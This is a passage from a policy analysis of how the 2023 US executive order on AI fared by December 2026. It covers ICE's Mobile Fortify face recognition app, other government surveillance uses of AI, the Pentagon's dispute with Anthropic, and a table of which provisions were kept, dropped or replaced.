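Another clause weakens a possible outside check by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which their missions depend. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in their dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that one federal court found a designation unconstitutional, while an appeals court upheld a parallel one. Civil-liberties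 groups had feared in 2023 that companies would have too much influence over the rules, but in this dispute a company was trying to impose a limit on surveillance that the government would not accept.

### How immigration and police agencies used AI

In June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. According to internal documents the site later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

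Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told his staff that it treated a face recognition match as definitive, even when a birth certificate contradicted it. A department directive from September 2023 had barred using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

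The number of errors is unknown, but 404 Media reported testimony about a woman in Oregon whom officers scanned twice, getting a different name each time. Her case shows why an officer should not treat a match as final.

The Department of Homeland Security's public list of AI systems, released in January 2026, classed the app as high-impact. Officers had been using the app since May 2025, but according to ICE's entry, the agency was still working on the impact assessment, which OMB's deadline did not yet require. The public could see from the list, which OMB had kept from the Biden years, that the assessment was missing, but the list gave nobody a way to stop the scans in the meantime.

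Immigration agencies used AI and commercial data in other ways too. ICE agreed in April 2025 to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it choose and track people for deportation. Axios reported in March that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas. In September 404 Media reported that ICE was buying a tool that tracks phones through commercial location data, a practice the agency had said it had ended. Agencies made these choices once the White House favoured faster adoption, but Biden's rules might not have prevented them, because those rules allowed waivers and never restricted the purchase of data.

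Neither president's rules covered city police. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that New Orleans officers had received automatic alerts for two years when a private camera network recognised someone on a watchlist, despite a city ordinance limiting face recognition. Police had paused the alerts in April.

### Survival as evidence of authorship

These events are better evidence of support in 2025 and 2026 than of who shaped the text in 2023. Government testing returned because Mythos alarmed officials. Bessent and Cairncross, who revived the idea, had no part in Biden's order. Sacks, who negotiated the limits on the new testing, had accused Anthropic of using safety rules for regulatory capture. Security researchers may have helped write the 2023 reporting duty, but its voluntary successor is not evidence of how much they contributed.

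Legal form also affected what lasted. A president cannot undo a published report. A statute required OMB to keep some guidance on AI, and the company testing agreements did not depend on the order. So a provision could survive without having had a powerful sponsor in 2023.

A group's later defeat is also weak evidence that it lacked influence over the order. Businesses had clearly wanted the order's measures on skilled immigration, and Biden's administration began to carry them out. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, but this doesn't show that technology companies lacked influence over the visa provisions two years earlier. The National AI Research Resource, a shared computing pilot that began in January 2024, continued under Trump. Academics and companies had both supported it, so its survival doesn't help to separate their influence.

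| Part of the 2023 order | By January 2025 | By December 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' reports | One known survey; permanent rule unfinished | Voluntary review of some models | Dropped, then revived in a weaker legal form |
| Government testing of models | Agreements with two companies | Renamed centre; agreements with at least five | Kept |
| Study of open weights | Report advised monitoring | Federal policy encouraged open models | Finished |
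| Screening of gene orders | Framework published | Trump ordered a revision | Kept, with changes |
| Safeguards for government AI | OMB memo, with many extensions | Shorter OMB list | Kept in part |
| Discrimination checks on government AI | Part of OMB's minimum practices | No specific duty | Dropped |
| Guidance on hiring and tenant screening | Published | Weaker enforcement; 1965 contractor order revoked | Finished, then undermined |
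| Report on AI in criminal justice | Published | No binding rules for city police | Finished |
| Review of purchased data | Consultation complete | No government-wide guidance | Dropped |
| National security safeguards | Memorandum with specific bans | New memorandum with a general ban on unlawful surveillance | Replaced |
| Shared research computing | Pilot running | Programme continued | Kept |
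| Easier skilled immigration | Partly carried out | $100,000 charge introduced in 2025 | Reversed in part |
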